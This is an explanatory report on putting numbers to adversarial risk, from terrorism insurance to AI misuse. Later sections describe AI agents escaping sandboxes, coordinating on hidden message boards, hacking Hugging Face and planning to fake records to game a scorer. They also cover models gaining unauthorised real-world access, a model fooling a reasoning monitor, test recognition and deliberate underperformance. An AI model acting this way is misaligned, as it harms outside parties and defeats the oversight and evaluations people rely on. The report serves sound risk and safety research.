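It is unclear whether most insurers cover AI losses. In September 2026 Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND published a study of the policy wordings that insurers file with American regulators. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that the largest group of insurers neither cover nor exclude AI losses explicitly. Some insurers now exclude them. Verisk, whose standard wordings appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January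 2026, though RAND doesn't know how many insurers have adopted them. Others, including Munich Re and a few specialist firms, sell cover for AI failures. Insurers that leave their cover unclear are repeating what property insurers did before NotPetya, and a large enough loss would probably land them in court too.

RAND also warns that many companies depend on the same few AI models, so one failure or one method of attack could affect all of them. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* raises the same concern, but argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

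### Modelling terrorists

Terrorism insurers had an even worse record to learn from. *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) lists the costliest attacks in 2005 dollars. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused about $21 billion in insured property and business losses, while the next costliest attack, a bombing in London, caused $1 billion. An actuary who had averaged the losses from every earlier attack would have greatly underestimated the losses in 2001.

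Modellers tried to allow for terrorists' reactions from the start. In early 2002, John Major of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter used game theory to do this (Insurance Journal, 2002). That September, the modelling firm RMS launched a terrorism model also based on game theory. Gordon Woo, the mathematician who designed it, describes the approach in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*.

Experts sort cities and types of building into tiers by how attractive they are to terrorists. Woo assumes that attractiveness, *U*, falls by a constant factor from one tier to the next. Terrorists avoid well-defended targets, and the most attractive ones tend to have the best defences, so the probability of an attack rises more slowly than attractiveness:

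P(target) ∝ U^(λ − 1)

where λ describes how quickly extra spending on defence stops helping. Take three targets with attractiveness 4, 2 and 1, and let λ be 1.5. If terrorists chose in proportion to attractiveness, the odds would be 57%, 29% and 14%. Woo's formula gives 45%, 32% and 23%, which moves some of the risk from the famous skyscraper to less prominent buildings.

The formula allows for displacement on average, but it doesn't include a particular building's defences. If the skyscraper's owner installs barriers, the building's probability stays at 45% until an expert changes an input.

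Woo also lets the risk change over time. After a successful attack, security tightens and terrorists wait for it to relax. If they succeed on average two years after security relaxes, and strict security lasts ten years, there will be one success every 12 years. If strict security lasts only two years, there will be one every four years.

Mitchell and Silke compared the technical documents of the three models that insurers commonly use, one of which belongs to Guy Carpenter, where Mitchell works. All three now base their probabilities on past attacks and expert opinion, and the methods have changed little since their launch. Sunstone, the Guy Carpenter model, gives an attack in the past five years a weight of 0.65 and one more than 25 years old a weight of 0.02. Experts can then raise or lower each result by at most 20%. The databases contain mostly attacks that at least partly succeeded,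 so a country whose police foil nine in ten plots can look much like a country with no plots.

The models also cover very different risks. Sunstone includes about 1.3 million possible targets worldwide, and the RMS model about 7,000 in large Western cities. Of the three, only Sunstone includes shootings and trucks driven into crowds. Insurers can still use any of them to work out how much they would owe if a large bomb exploded on a given street. That amount doesn't depend on terrorists' choices, and knowing it helps an insurer avoid covering too many buildings within the same few hundred metres.

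### The government backstop

After 2001, American insurers began excluding terrorism, and construction projects stalled because lenders required the cover (Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026)). In 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover but doesn't require businesses to buy it. The Treasury pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible if it certifies the attack and total insured losses pass $200 million. An insurer with $600 million of losses and a $100 million deductible would pay $200 million, and the Treasury would pay $400 million.

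No attack has triggered the programme, which expires at the end of 2027. The House of Representatives voted in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the Senate passed its own version on 28 September. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, says that the two chambers still had to agree on one text. Hermann, in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, says that a House committee had earlier rejected, by 49 votes to 2, an amendment to cut the federal share to 70%.

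Critics object that cheap protection makes people careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection. *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* finds that American insurers spread their terrorism risks much less widely than ordinary property risks, and presents this as tentative evidence of moral hazard. Building owners may also spend less on barriers if cover is cheap.

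Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2004) argue in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* that discouraging some spending on protection can help. Suppose the owner of one tower spends $1 million on barriers and the terrorists attack the tower next door instead. The first owner is better off, but the country has lost $1 million and suffered an attack anyway. A subsidy that persuaded the owner to buy insurance instead of barriers would have saved the money. If the barriers would have made the terrorists give up, the same subsidy does harm. The field studies of displacement found that protection sometimes diverts attackers and sometimes deters them, so this argument alone isn't enough to determine how large the subsidy should be.

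The backstop may not cover a catastrophic cyberattack. In a 2025 report that Hermann describes, GAO concluded that many such attacks might not count as violent or dangerous, or as attempts to coerce the American public or government. The law's conditions on where the damage occurs also raise problems, GAO found. It suggested that any federal cover for cyberterrorism might need to be a separate programme, with security requirements or incentives to keep companies investing in their own defences.

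## How well can the misuse of AI be put into numbers?

AI can cause losses with or without an attacker, and an analyst should calculate the risk differently in each case. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* how Google DeepMind groups the ways AI could do severe harm.

| Type of risk | What drives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | A hacker uses a model to attack critical infrastructure |
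| Misalignment | The AI is an adversary | A model gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | The world is complex | An AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed repair |
| Structural risks | Incentives and culture | Many people and AI systems together cause harm that no single one is to blame for |

The groups overlap, since a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it escape. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well for AI's mistakes as it does for human ones. Misuse is harder to calculate because it involves people who react, the same hackers and terrorists as before but with better tools. (With misaligned AI, the adversary may be the very system that the developers are testing.)

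### Actors, attempts, success and damage

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published a method for estimating the harm from misuse. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin by choosing scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack. One example is a criminal gang that uses ransomware against small companies. For each scenario they calculate

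expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success depends on a chain of steps, much like a path through an event tree. Suppose the gang can get into a network through a phishing email, which works 30% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. Either is enough, so its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If the gang then has a 50% chance of spreading through the network and a 40% chance of locking the files, the whole attack succeeds 8.8% of the time.

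The researchers first estimate every factor for attackers without AI, using past incidents, and ask a specialist to review the figures. They tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he had to assess, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers catch large errors, but only one person was tested.

Nobody has measured directly how AI changes these factors, so Murray and colleagues rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, experts imagine an AI model that can solve it but nothing harder, and estimate how likely a gang with full access to that model would be to write working malware. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values.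 The experts discuss their answers and estimate again. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

Modest help at each step of an attack can greatly increase the attack's overall chance of success. If AI makes each of four steps 20% more likely to succeed, the whole attack succeeds about twice as often (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

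*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the experts assessed only one, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five different experts.

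With the best AI available in late 2025, the estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. It was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor explained the increase across the scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The explanation from the simulated experts was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction seems to come from the method. The simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than those for attackers without AI, which removed some of the extreme losses that had raised the average.

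Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario for small companies, and their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower, and the estimated increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. If the humans were right, the results for the other eight scenarios may be far too low. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because they had overlooked the figure without AI.

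Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as judging which step of an attack to defend first.

One of the study's two benchmarks, Cybench, also went out of date quickly. The researchers used 55% as the best score in late 2025. By July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) had rejected Cybench as an indicator because the top score was about 93%. Once models can solve nearly every task, the benchmark can't distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

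### If attacks work better, who else will try?

Murray and colleagues admit that they don't measure how the number of actors varies with the chance of success, although they expect more people to attack when success is more likely. This is the familiar problem that threat depends on vulnerability, and it can change the estimate a great deal. If 10 actors each make 2 attempts a year with a 5% chance of success, there will be one successful attack a year on average. If AI doubles the chance of success, there will be two. If the better odds also attract 10 more actors, there will be four successful attacks a year.

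As with airport barriers, the same omission undervalues a safeguard that deters attackers. If a safeguard brings the chance of success back down to 5% and half of the 20 actors give up, successful attacks fall from four a year to one. An estimate that assumed all 20 kept trying would put them at two.

The method partly allows for this, because experts estimate the number of actors separately for each level of AI ability, and the researchers ask them to consider whether AI would tempt newcomers. A careful expert would therefore write down 20 actors instead of 10 and get the right total. But the estimate can still be too low when the expert is unsure how much AI will help. Suppose it may help a little, with 10 actors succeeding 5% of the time, or a lot, with 30 actors succeeding 15% of the time, and both are equally likely. With two attempts per actor, the expected number of successes is either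 one or nine, for an average of five. If the computer draws the number of actors and the chance of success separately, the average will instead be 20 × 2 × 10%, or four.

Murray and colleagues also left defenders' reactions out of the cyberattack study because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do.

Other models have similar gaps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, describes most current models as snapshots of a likely attack on an assumed defence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which ones affect the probabilities of others. Such a network can include defences, but in its standard form the arrows can't make a loop, so it can't represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

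Modellers can add these reactions in other ways, for example by simulating many attackers and defenders over time, but then they have to guess more numbers. They could also keep the models simple and replace them often. People at the workshop doubted that the field had enough staff and money to keep up.

### Orders of magnitude instead of dollars

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) don't try to produce precise figures in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. An engineer can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its transformers and cables, but a neural network has no parts that can be treated this way. The researchers compare assessing a neural network to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

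Their method is broader than SaferAI's. Assessors go through what an AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and trace how each might lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, and a software tool combines the results into a report card. Murray and colleagues note that this search is systematic but may turn up an overwhelming number of scenarios. They give Wisakanto's formula for likelihood as

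P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose these three probabilities are 50%, 1% and 10%, which multiply to 1 in 2,000. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27, so it is better to report a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 than a single number. But a safeguard that halves the chance of misuse would lower the result to 1 in 4,000, which is still in the band, so a company couldn't use the band to tell whether the safeguard was worth having. Assessors also still have to estimate the chance of misuse themselves, as the experts did for terrorists' choices in the bioterrorism assessment.

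### Forecasts of an epidemic

Estimates of the risk from biological weapons have far fewer past attacks to draw on than estimates for ransomware. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the largest study of expert opinion on how AI might change this risk. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also forecast how that chance would change if AI models gained particular abilities, and how it would change under various safeguards.

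In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of these epidemics at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. Safeguards would then have to prevent four-fifths of the epidemics to bring the risk back to 0.3%.

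An expert who forecasts the whole risk at once can allow for AI attracting new attackers, without treating the number of actors and their chance of success as separate. But nobody else can see whether the expert did so. Waiting for the outcome would also reveal little about the forecast's accuracy, because 20 years without such an epidemic is likely whether the true risk is 1.5% a year (a 74% chance) or 0.3% (a 94% chance).

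One part of the forecast, whether access to AI models improves people's laboratory skills, is easier to test. The organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of this, and the institute asked forecasters to predict the result. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the generalists were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028, and the forecasts moved closer together.

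This is the kind of smaller, testable question that JASON recommended for terrorism. But the trial could test only the forecasts of laboratory skill, not those of an epidemic. Participants thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the risk of an outbreak would only double. Presumably they expected other obstacles to remain, or few people with the skill to want to cause an outbreak.

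### Safeguards against attackers who adapt

SaferAI's cyberattack estimates assume that attackers can fully use an AI model, because people can still bypass the safeguards on even the best models. Murray and colleagues suggest that future versions could multiply the harm by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. That chance has to be estimated from tests, and many tests only check whether a safeguard stops a fixed list of old attacks.

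*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop users from getting harmful help from a model, and others to stop outsiders from planting instructions that turn a model against its user. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario.

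An error this large would matter more than anything else in a risk estimate. Suppose unrestricted misuse of a model would cause $100 million of harm a year. A company that trusted the fixed test would multiply this by 1% and expect $1 million of harm, whereas using the 95% from the adapted attacks would give $95 million.

The second figure is probably too high for an ordinary criminal. Nasr and colleagues are specialists, and they assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. They asked whether each defence could fail, not how much it would cost to break. They also tested the defences one at a time, while a company can combine several and close suspicious accounts.

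Closing accounts matters because repeated attempts take little effort. If an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If the company closes the account after 10 attempts, the chance is 9.6%, but it rises if the attacker opens another account and keeps trying.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that automated tests are repeatable and cover many cases, but are poor at capturing the trial and error of real misuse. In the two alternatives it describes, experts play the attacker or researchers measure how much a model helps people with a task. Google DeepMind gives its mock attackers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may put in much more effort. Shah and colleagues say that this kind of testing can measure how hard it is to get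 dangerous help from a model, but that more research is needed to relate the result to the overall risk.

### What misusers have done

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they detect, and Anthropic's from 2025 suggest that AI has brought in new attackers as well as helping existing ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* cites their accounts of North Koreans with minimal coding ability who used AI to hold engineering jobs at large American companies, and of people with no expertise in cryptography who sold ransomware to other criminals. Without AI, some of these people would probably not have been counted as threat actors. In November 2025 Anthropic also described what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI.

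Criminals also change their methods for other reasons. Clop, the gang behind the MOVEit thefts, used to both steal and lock companies' files, but Murray and colleagues say it increasingly just steals them. An estimate based on the old method would include the cost of unlocking files even for attacks in which the gang locked none.

Records of real attacks can also show which steps take the most resources. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and others that drew on more than 12,000 incidents involving AI. They looked for steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources and measured how much less those steps take with AI. This could help supply the missing link between success and the number of actors, since more people can carry out an attack that needs fewer resources. But someone still has to estimate how many of them would want to.

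Companies' reports cover only the misusers they catch. If a company closes a criminal's account and the criminal switches to a model that anyone can download, the company will record less misuse even though the crime continues. Public databases of software flaws don't usually record whether AI played a part in an attack. Jackson and colleagues add that as AI becomes routine for attackers, researchers will find it harder to tell what attacks would look like without it, and so how much difference it makes.

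### Should these estimates limit what companies can release?

Under the European Union's code of practice, companies with the most advanced AI should model and estimate the severe risks their systems pose to society. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, doesn't define them, and experts don't agree on what they are. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and produce estimates that aren't comparable.

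Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. They test whether a model can do something dangerous, and add safeguards if it can. If it can't, they don't need to estimate how many people would like to misuse it. This avoids the hardest estimate, much as the design basis threat does for nuclear plants. But a company still has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to need safeguards, and how strong those safeguards should be. Murray and colleagues object that a company that doesn't measure risk can't show how much its safeguards reduce risk, or that they are sufficient.

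The thresholds also differ between companies. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's describe what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic once said it couldn't yet define a threshold for cyberattacks, and its February 2026 policy dropped the category, though the company still tests for these abilities.

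Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds for misuse based on expected harm. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their assumptions about attackers, keeping the added harm from a model that can carry out a complete attack below $1 billion a year would mean limiting its exposure to misuse to at most about 1.5% of what it would be if anyone could use it. That implies a public release would add about $67 billion of harm a year. The limit rises to 7.5% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and falls to 0.75% if it costs $1 trillion.

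They call these figures illustrative. The $1 billion figure comes from a California law about single incidents, while their total covers a year of attacks. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any threshold.

The minimum threshold they propose for cyberattacks covers any model that can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and it doesn't depend on the dollar figures. No model before 2026 had completed the attack. Of two models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. So even people who favour limits based on expected harm have proposed a capability threshold, though outsiders can check it more easily than a company's private tests.

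The best argument for putting numbers on the risk of misuse is that they can be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays level, its makers will have to reconsider, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to refute. They would like AI to have numerical risk limits like those in aviation, where American regulators require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

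Engineers can work towards that standard because they can test parts and count failures. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check models of catastrophic AI risk this way, which was also JASON's objection to models of catastrophic terrorism. AI risk models also cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so their totals are closer to a minimum estimate of the risk. A regulator could use a high total as a reason to restrict an AI model, but a low total would be poor evidence that the model is safe to release.

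Estimates that are too uncertain to set a limit may still help a company choose between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the damage but the same safeguard prevents the most damage in all of them, the company can have more confidence in that choice. This works only if the models make different assumptions about how attackers behave. If they all assume that attackers won't change their behaviour, the same safeguard may come out best in every model even though attackers can easily get round it.

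## What changes when the AI system itself may be the adversary?

When a company estimates the risk of misuse, the adversary is someone else, so the company can at least test its own model. Google DeepMind's classification also includes misaligned AI, in which case the model being tested may be the adversary. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would elsewhere. Good results may therefore show only how the model behaves during tests.

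### Can a model recognise a test?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 AI models which of 746 records of AI models at work came from tests and which came from ordinary use. There were 413 records from tests and 333 from ordinary use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of ordinary use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

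Some of this may come from models recognising a writing style. Models from all three companies rated ordinary work by Claude models as the least test-like, and which model produced a record explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues correct for part of this. They also asked the models outright, which shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked but not whether it would look for one unprompted.

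Models' written reasoning gives some evidence on that. Li and colleagues cite the evaluator Apollo Research, which ran tests for scheming and saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about the test in up to a third of runs. In Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a new model's alignment because the model mentioned the test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

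*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are different things. The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its remarks about testing. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others, who found that such remarks had little effect on what models did.

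The remarks are also rare in some settings. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found them in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition for 11 of 15 models. The study examined how models respond to hints about preferences, so it gave them little reason to suspect a safety test. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has.

### What a clean record is worth

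Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model never misbehaves. If the tests are a fair sample of real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if the model recognises 900 of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are informative, and that upper limit rises to about 3%. Running 10,000 tests wouldn't help if the model recognised 9,900 of them. By contrast, a hydrologist learns more from a longer record, because a river flows the same way whether or not there is a gauge in it.

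A model that sometimes mistakes a test for real work is easier to catch. Suppose one interaction in 100 is a test and the model spots 80% of tests. Over 10,000 interactions, it will face 100 tests and mistake about 20 of them for real work. If it misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is testing it, the developer will catch it about 20 times. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) cites a result by Chen and others that enough tests of this kind will either expose a misaligned AI or make it behave, provided that its memory of earlier tests is imperfect. However, a model that spotted 99.9% of tests would have about a 90% chance of getting through all 100 without being caught.

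### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it puts on its products because it wanted to measure their full ability. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

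OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found flaws in a shared server that supplied them with software, and used the server to leave one another messages and reach the internet. From there they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on another company. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had first said they were after the solutions. The agents could already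 work out the hidden codes, but they expected the scorer to check their records and reject any code obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical". But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

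### Mistaking the world for a test

Anthropic searched its records and found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to it. The models treated the real world as a test, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness.

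At least, most of them said they did. In July Anthropic took these statements at face value, but in September it concluded that it shouldn't have. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Researchers then edited the record to make this evidence clearer and reran the model from that point. It acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another case, an internal research model stopped on its own once it worked out that its target was real, though in most reruns it continued.

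On 9 October Anthropic reported more unintended actions, this time on real websites. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one from July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages. The model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police never investigated the tip, which was marked as spam, but they called the delay in telling them "unacceptable".

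The false tip looks more like a mistake than an attack. Other cases in the same report are closer to July's because they include models that exploited flaws on outside servers and got round restrictions to reach paywalled data. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### An adversary, or a system after a score?

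The agents that attacked Hugging Face gathered information and chose actions to reach a goal, as an intelligent adversary would. They also got round defences. In early July, OpenAI blocked one of their known routes out and rebuilt the shared server, which incidentally wiped an earlier message board. Within days, agents in the next round of tests had set up a new board and found other ways out.

The agents' goal was narrow, however. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many agents discussed faking their own records, but in every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases, and no attempts to evade oversight.

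A system that only pursues a high score is fairly predictable. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI could therefore prevent much of the trouble by removing impossible tasks or rewarding agents that report them. These changes might not work on a system with lasting goals of its own, which might do every task properly while waiting for a better opportunity to pursue those goals.

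The investigation can't fully separate the two. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but the agreement with OpenAI left that question out. Wijk and colleagues also had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of them. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

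### A simulation of the next break-in

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, applied the event-tree method to this kind of incident in September. They split it into five stages, and harm occurs only if the agent gets through all five. Putting the average of every input into their equations gives these chances:

| Stage | Weak controls | Layered controls |
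|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to cheat | 36% | 36% |
| It gets out of the sandbox | 53% | 35% |
| It obtains usable access | 46% | 25% |
| It keeps that access long enough | 32% | 21% |
| Nobody detects it in time | 75% | 33% |
| All five | 2.1% | 0.23% |

The full study varied the inputs over 100,000 simulated runs for each set of controls. Harm occurred in 2.5% of runs with weak controls, 1.9% with strong network isolation alone, 1.1% with strong monitoring alone and 0.3% with all the controls strong. These results are slightly higher than the products in the table because a very capable agent does better at several stages at once.

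Ozer and colleagues say that their inputs are judgements, not measurements, and that the percentages have no meaning outside the model. They use the percentages only to compare controls. To check the comparison, they changed every coefficient at random by up to 25%, and layered controls came out best in all 300 trials. This check provides limited reassurance because layered controls were bound to beat weak ones. In the model's equations, a stronger control can only lower the risk, and changing the coefficients by up to 25% never reverses that.

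Even if the 0.3% figure were correct, the risk would not be small for a company that runs many agents. With 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one incident would be 95%, and OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents.

Ozer and colleagues also accept that an escape results from the agent's own optimisation, not from a part failing at random. They therefore think the problem fits adversarial risk analysis, and call a full analysis of that kind "a natural next step".

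### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the probabilities for each stage can also give a badly wrong answer when the stages' failures share a cause. If an agent has a 10% chance of getting through each of five independent stages, its chance of getting through all of them is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that some common cause, such as a badly configured server, is present 5% of the time and raises the agent's chance at every stage to 90%. The rest of the time its chance at each stage is 5.8%, which keeps the average at 10%. The chance of getting through all five becomes

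0.05 × 0.9⁵ + 0.95 × 0.058⁵ ≈ 3%

This is about 3,000 times the first figure, although testing each safeguard separately would give the same 10% in both cases. A sixth safeguard of the same kind would cut the first figure to a tenth but the second only from 2.95% to 2.66%. Making the common cause rarer would help far more.

The incidents of 2026 had common causes of this kind. The same outside company built the tests behind all four of Anthropic's cases. In the tests that went wrong at OpenAI, the company had used neither its product safeguards nor its monitoring of agents' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

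A model's own reasoning can also be a common cause of failure. Anthropic later ran the Mythos 5 record through a monitor that reads models' reasoning, and the monitor missed the attack because it treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Ozer and colleagues let capability and monitoring each affect more than one stage in their equations, but they warn that a single misconfiguration could weaken isolation, credentials and monitoring together by more than the equations allow.

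### Arguing that a model can't do harm

A developer can avoid the question of motives by showing that a model could not do serious harm even if it tried. This is one type of safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a nuclear plant operator, who argues that the guards can defeat the attacker in the design basis threat, the developer argues that the model is too weak to require such defenses.

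The argument requires the model to try its best in tests of ability, but not to be honest about its aims. Li and colleagues note that models may deliberately underperform, so evaluation awareness can undermine this argument too.

Rising capability is a bigger problem. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
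|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A developer whose model succeeds at 80% of the steps has a good argument from inability, but that argument may not hold for the next model. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its leading models that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage, but it could not simply have reused that conclusion for Mythos 5.

Tests can also understate what a model can do with more time or more help. Most of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had used a huge amount of computation on their tasks, and Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together achieved things no single agent would have managed. A safety case based on testing one agent for an hour would not have accounted for these capabilities.

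### How much distrust is too much?

A developer that can't show a model is harmless can plan for the worst and give it no information. Fudenberg and Liang examine when this is too cautious. They consider a hospital that decides how much information to give an AI. The AI may be aligned, and always help, or misaligned, and always do as much damage as it can without contradicting what the hospital knows.

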